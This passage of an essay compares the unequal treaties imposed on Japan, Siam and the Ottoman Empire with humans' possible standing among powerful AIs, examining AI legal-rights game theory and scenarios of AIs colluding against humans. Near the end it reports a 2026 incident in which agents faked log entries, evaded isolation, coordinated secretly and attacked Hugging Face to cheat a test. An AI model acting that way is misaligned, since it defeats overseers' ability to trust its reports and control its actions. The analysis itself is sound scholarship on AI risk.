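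Humans would also need to do work that AIs would pay for, and Salib and Goldstein are less confident that they could. People retrain slowly. Many American workers never recovered after their jobs moved to China in the early 2000s, and AI could make human skills obsolete in years instead of decades.

If only some people became enhanced, they might not speak for the rest. The cases give reason to worry about this. Japan imposed consular courts on Korea while it was still trying to get rid of the Western ones in Japan, and the Siamese elite wrote about villagers the way Europeans wrote about Asians. An enhanced minority could win standing for itself and then use it against everyone else. Even if it kept human governments and laws in place, it might not keep the values of the people who had lived under them.

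### The game between humans and AIs

The three states also rewrote their laws to suit the powers. Salib and Goldstein's detailed proposal for adapting human law to powerful AIs would let these systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms, as corporations can. Their main concern is misaligned AIs, which pursue goals humans do not want, and they defend these rights as a way to keep humans safe, whether or not AIs can suffer.

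Under current law, an AI system is property. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals has good reason to retrain or delete it, and the police and courts would support the company. A system that could plan ahead would therefore have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

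| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers do not matter, but their order assumes that the winner takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys part of what there is to win, and that it is better to attack than to defend.

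Salib and Goldstein first try giving AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans can still make AIs work mostly for human purposes, but an obedient AI now gets 1,500 instead of 0, and humans get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to fighting, which would get them 1,000, and humans prefer it to leaving the AIs alone, which would get humans 3,000. The result is an odd sort of peace, since AIs would gain by attacking if humans left them alone.

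It is also fragile. If attacking a player who holds back earned 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AIs at least 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile. This would leave humans with at most 2,999, which is less than they could get by leaving the AIs alone, so no level of protection would produce a stable peace. Better protections also require humans to give up more, and AIs could reasonably expect humans to withdraw those protections later.

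Contracts work differently because both sides gain. An honest sale is worth 3 to each party, and no sale is worth 1. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods without paying, or a seller who keeps both the money and the goods, gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Both parties expect to be cheated, so they do not trade. If a court can make the cheat pay compensation, cheating earns only 2, and both parties prefer the honest sale.

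No court could enforce a contract in which AIs promised not to destroy humanity, because the court would not survive the breach. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Each sale earns both sides 3, while an attack earns the attacker 5,000. Since a player can attack only once but can trade repeatedly, trade earns each side more after 1,667 sales, when its total reaches 5,001.

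Mutual attack is still a stable outcome in this new game, because a player who expects an attack does better by fighting. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

### How secure is peace through trade?

The model makes trade look safer than it is. A player who attacks ends with 5,000 however long it has been trading, as if the attack wiped out its earlier earnings, but a real attacker might keep them. In the three-round version in the article's appendix, each round of cooperation earns 4 and a successful attack earns 10. Cooperating throughout earns 12, which beats 10, but a player who cooperated twice, kept the 8 and then attacked would have 18.

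Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, the practice of valuing a future gain less than a present one. They write that including it would generally just mean that more sales were necessary, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each sale is worth even 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total never passes 3,000, however long trade continues.

Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour but charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant, because doing the work herself would cost $500 in lost fees. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its machines, even if it could do the job better. But if it was short of energy, which humans also use, Salib and Goldstein accept that it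 would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

The argument applies only to AIs of moderate power, which could not be sure of winning a war without heavy losses. If an AI had nothing to fear or gain from humans, its legal rights would make no difference.

The unequal treaties suggest another limit. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein 2024), a shorter version of their argument, cites the peaceful effects of trade between countries. But under Bowring's commercial treaty with Siam, Britain traded there peacefully for decades while its consuls tried British subjects and Siam could not set its own import duties. Trade gave Britain a reason not to ruin Siam, but no reason to treat it as an equal. Humans might similarly survive and even prosper as trading partners without having much say.

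### Humans as the ones who grant rights

At present AIs are the outsiders and humans decide what standing they have, so the capitulations are a closer parallel to Salib and Goldstein's proposal than Japan's legal codes. The sultans first granted these privileges to foreigners when Europe feared the Ottomans. By 1881 the Ottoman government was the weaker side, and when it tried to cancel the privileges, the embassies refused.

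Salib and Goldstein consider the danger that humans could not take the rights back. They think people would unite to revoke them if AIs attempted a takeover and failed. This seems plausible if the attempt is early and obvious, but it is less reassuring if AIs gain influence gradually and lawfully, as European merchants did in Constantinople.

But the proposal avoids what Ali Pasha disliked most about the capitulations, because it would put AIs under human courts instead of exempting them from those courts. It would also attach conditions. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and require them to record how they use computing power. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves, since an AI that could multiply freely might soon outnumber humans. They add that penalties can deter an AI only if it has property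 or freedoms to lose.

### Who would advise the humans?

Human judges and officials would need help with contracts that AIs had drafted and could understand far better. Siam had a similar problem with European law, but it could choose advisers from a country that wanted little from it, and Siam's ministers could understand the advice, reject it and learn from it.

Humans would probably need AI advisers, and one with no stake in the outcome might be hard to find. If most AIs were copies of a few models, the same model might advise both sides. People could check an adviser's record on small questions, but that would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a negotiation over who holds power. Human officials might also be unable to learn enough from the adviser to take over its job.

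The adviser's own records might be unreliable. In the July 2026 tests at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) learned to make a log show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The entries were small experiments meant to fool an automated scorer, but a human supervisor might have to rely on the same logs.

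An agreement among AIs could exclude humans for a related reason. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay about AIs with human-level or greater abilities, describes how such systems might inspect one another's code to check that each would keep the agreement, or even build a common successor that combined their goals in agreed proportions. Humans could not do this, because they cannot yet write down their own values precisely or tell from a program's code whether it shares them. If an AI offered to check for them, they would have to trust its answer. Japan could publish its penal code for any European lawyer to read, but people have no comparable way to prove their intentions to a machine.

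### Being useful to rivals

Siam kept its central territory partly because neither Britain nor France would let the other take it. In 1854 Britain and France went to war on the Ottoman Empire's side because they did not want Russia to dominate it. Humans could hope for similar protection if several AIs competed and each needed human help.

Tom Davidson has proposed a strategy of this kind for present-day states in a newsletter published by Forethought. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the United States to become economically and militarily dominant as a result. Countries such as Britain, South Korea and Japan, which he calls middle powers, would fall far behind. But the United States needs them in its competition with China, and some supply chips or the machines that make chips. Davidson wants them to demand access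 to the best AI in return for their support, and to be ready to turn to China if the United States refuses. They might also insist on being able to disable American data centres if the United States later cut off their access.

As a backup, Davidson proposes a second stage in which the middle powers would use their remaining leverage to have superintelligence built to refuse to help the United States crush them. This would be much stronger than the guarantee of 1856, which the European powers could ignore once their interests changed. But Davidson acknowledges that to make the promise binding, the United States would have to give up the ability to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres, which would permanently hand military and political power to a machine. Other countries would also find it very hard to verify that the United States had done so.

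Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, gives similar advice to countries without leading AI companies. They could host data centres in exchange for access, or specialize in things that AI cannot easily replace, such as Dutch chip-making equipment or German and Japanese manufacturing. Leicht admits that this approach brings deep technological dependence and that none of these advantages is permanent. Access is already uncertain. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a small group of organizations, all in the United States.

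Both plans concern bargaining between governments, which can understand one another fairly well. The plans suggest that a weaker party should bargain while the stronger ones still need it, as Siam failed to do with France in 1917.

Humans now supply AIs with chips, electricity and repairs, which gives humans leverage. If AIs could run mines, factories and power stations themselves, that leverage would shrink, even if the AIs were still rivals of one another.

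### Would rival AIs combine against humans?

*A Common-Sense Case* argues that misaligned AIs would probably ally against humans even if they had no loyalty to one another. In its example, a tribe meets two industrial nations that both want to colonize its land. The nations hate each other, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one against the other. But the two nations understand each other better than either understands the tribe, and they meet far more often. Before it next meets the tribe, the first nation uses the offer as a threat in its other negotiations. The second learns of it and makes a better offer. The nations eventually divide the territory between them.

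The argument depends only on AIs being able to exchange proposals much faster with one another than with people. They need not be especially loyal or cruel. Korea's fate fits the argument well, because Russia invited Korea to The Hague and then used the invitation to bargain with Japan over Outer Mongolia. The Anglo-French declaration of 1896 fits only partly, because Britain and France did not consult Siam but still protected Bangkok.

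One commenter on the essay argued that colonizing nations mostly fought and competed with one another and cooperated very little. In North America, the commenter said, native peoples' choice of allies probably affected their fate, and the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. The essayist asked how often such peoples had ended up better off. The commenter claimed only that outcomes varied widely, not that these peoples had generally ended up better off.

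The commenter also questioned whether every AI would be hostile. AIs that partly shared human goals might form a coalition around humanity, much as democracies have allied against dictatorships. This seems to be the best hope for a strategy based on rivalry, but it depends on some AIs having at least partly the right goals. Britain had no particular concern for Siam, so it could refuse to help when France sent gunboats to Bangkok in 1893.

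Another commenter thought developers could prevent collusion by giving AIs small, separate tasks and erasing their memory after each one. Events in July 2026 showed that separation can fail. Wijk and colleagues, investigating for the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unauthorized message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored so that they could cheat. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

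Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title as the report that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved in the incident, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Copies of one model are more like officials of one empire than like rival powers such as Britain and France. The agents also shared a problem, since many of them had received tasks they could not complete honestly. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organize on a large scale without permission, and that apparently separate AIs may behave more like one party. Because these agents were not rivals, it does not show that AIs with conflicting goals would combine against humans.

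Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player, on the grounds that copies with the same goals would act as one if they could coordinate. The model therefore cannot show whether humans could gain from rivalry among AIs.

### The limits of the comparison

Humans begin in a far better position than the three states did. They own the computers, control the electricity and write the laws, whereas Japan and Siam made their first unequal treaties knowing what European fleets had done to China. Humans also build the AI systems and can try to train them to care about people, while no Japanese minister could decide what the next generation of British diplomats would want. If the training succeeded, humans might not need to earn standing at all. But Salib and Goldstein point out that nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intend.

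*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, accepts that AIs will become far more intelligent than humans but argues that voters, institutions and legislators can still prevent anyone, including the AI itself, from holding a monopoly on intelligence. Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire had no comparable power over the distribution of force in Europe. However, humans do not act as a single group. A company or country that fears falling behind may hand control to AIs even if most people would prefer to wait, and the essay warns that concentrated power could be the default.

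In other respects the three states were much better placed than humans would be among AI systems. Their people had the same natural abilities as Europeans, and they could copy most of what made Europe powerful. European legal codes were published in books, and British shipyards sold battleships. Japanese students learned French law in Paris, and twenty years after Boissonade arrived in Tokyo, Japanese professors were rewriting his code. A person can study how an AI reaches its answers but cannot learn to think at its speed or make a thousand copies of themselves.

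The European powers also had weaknesses that AIs might not share. In 1922 the Allied public was tired of war, which helped Turkey escape the Treaty of Sèvres. The powers usually wanted the inhabitants of other countries as customers, workers or taxpayers, while a sufficiently advanced AI might have no such use for people. Siam also had eight decades to learn how to deal with the powers' officials, who were no more intelligent in 1938, when the last foreign jurisdiction there was ending, than in 1855. AIs might become more intelligent over such a period.
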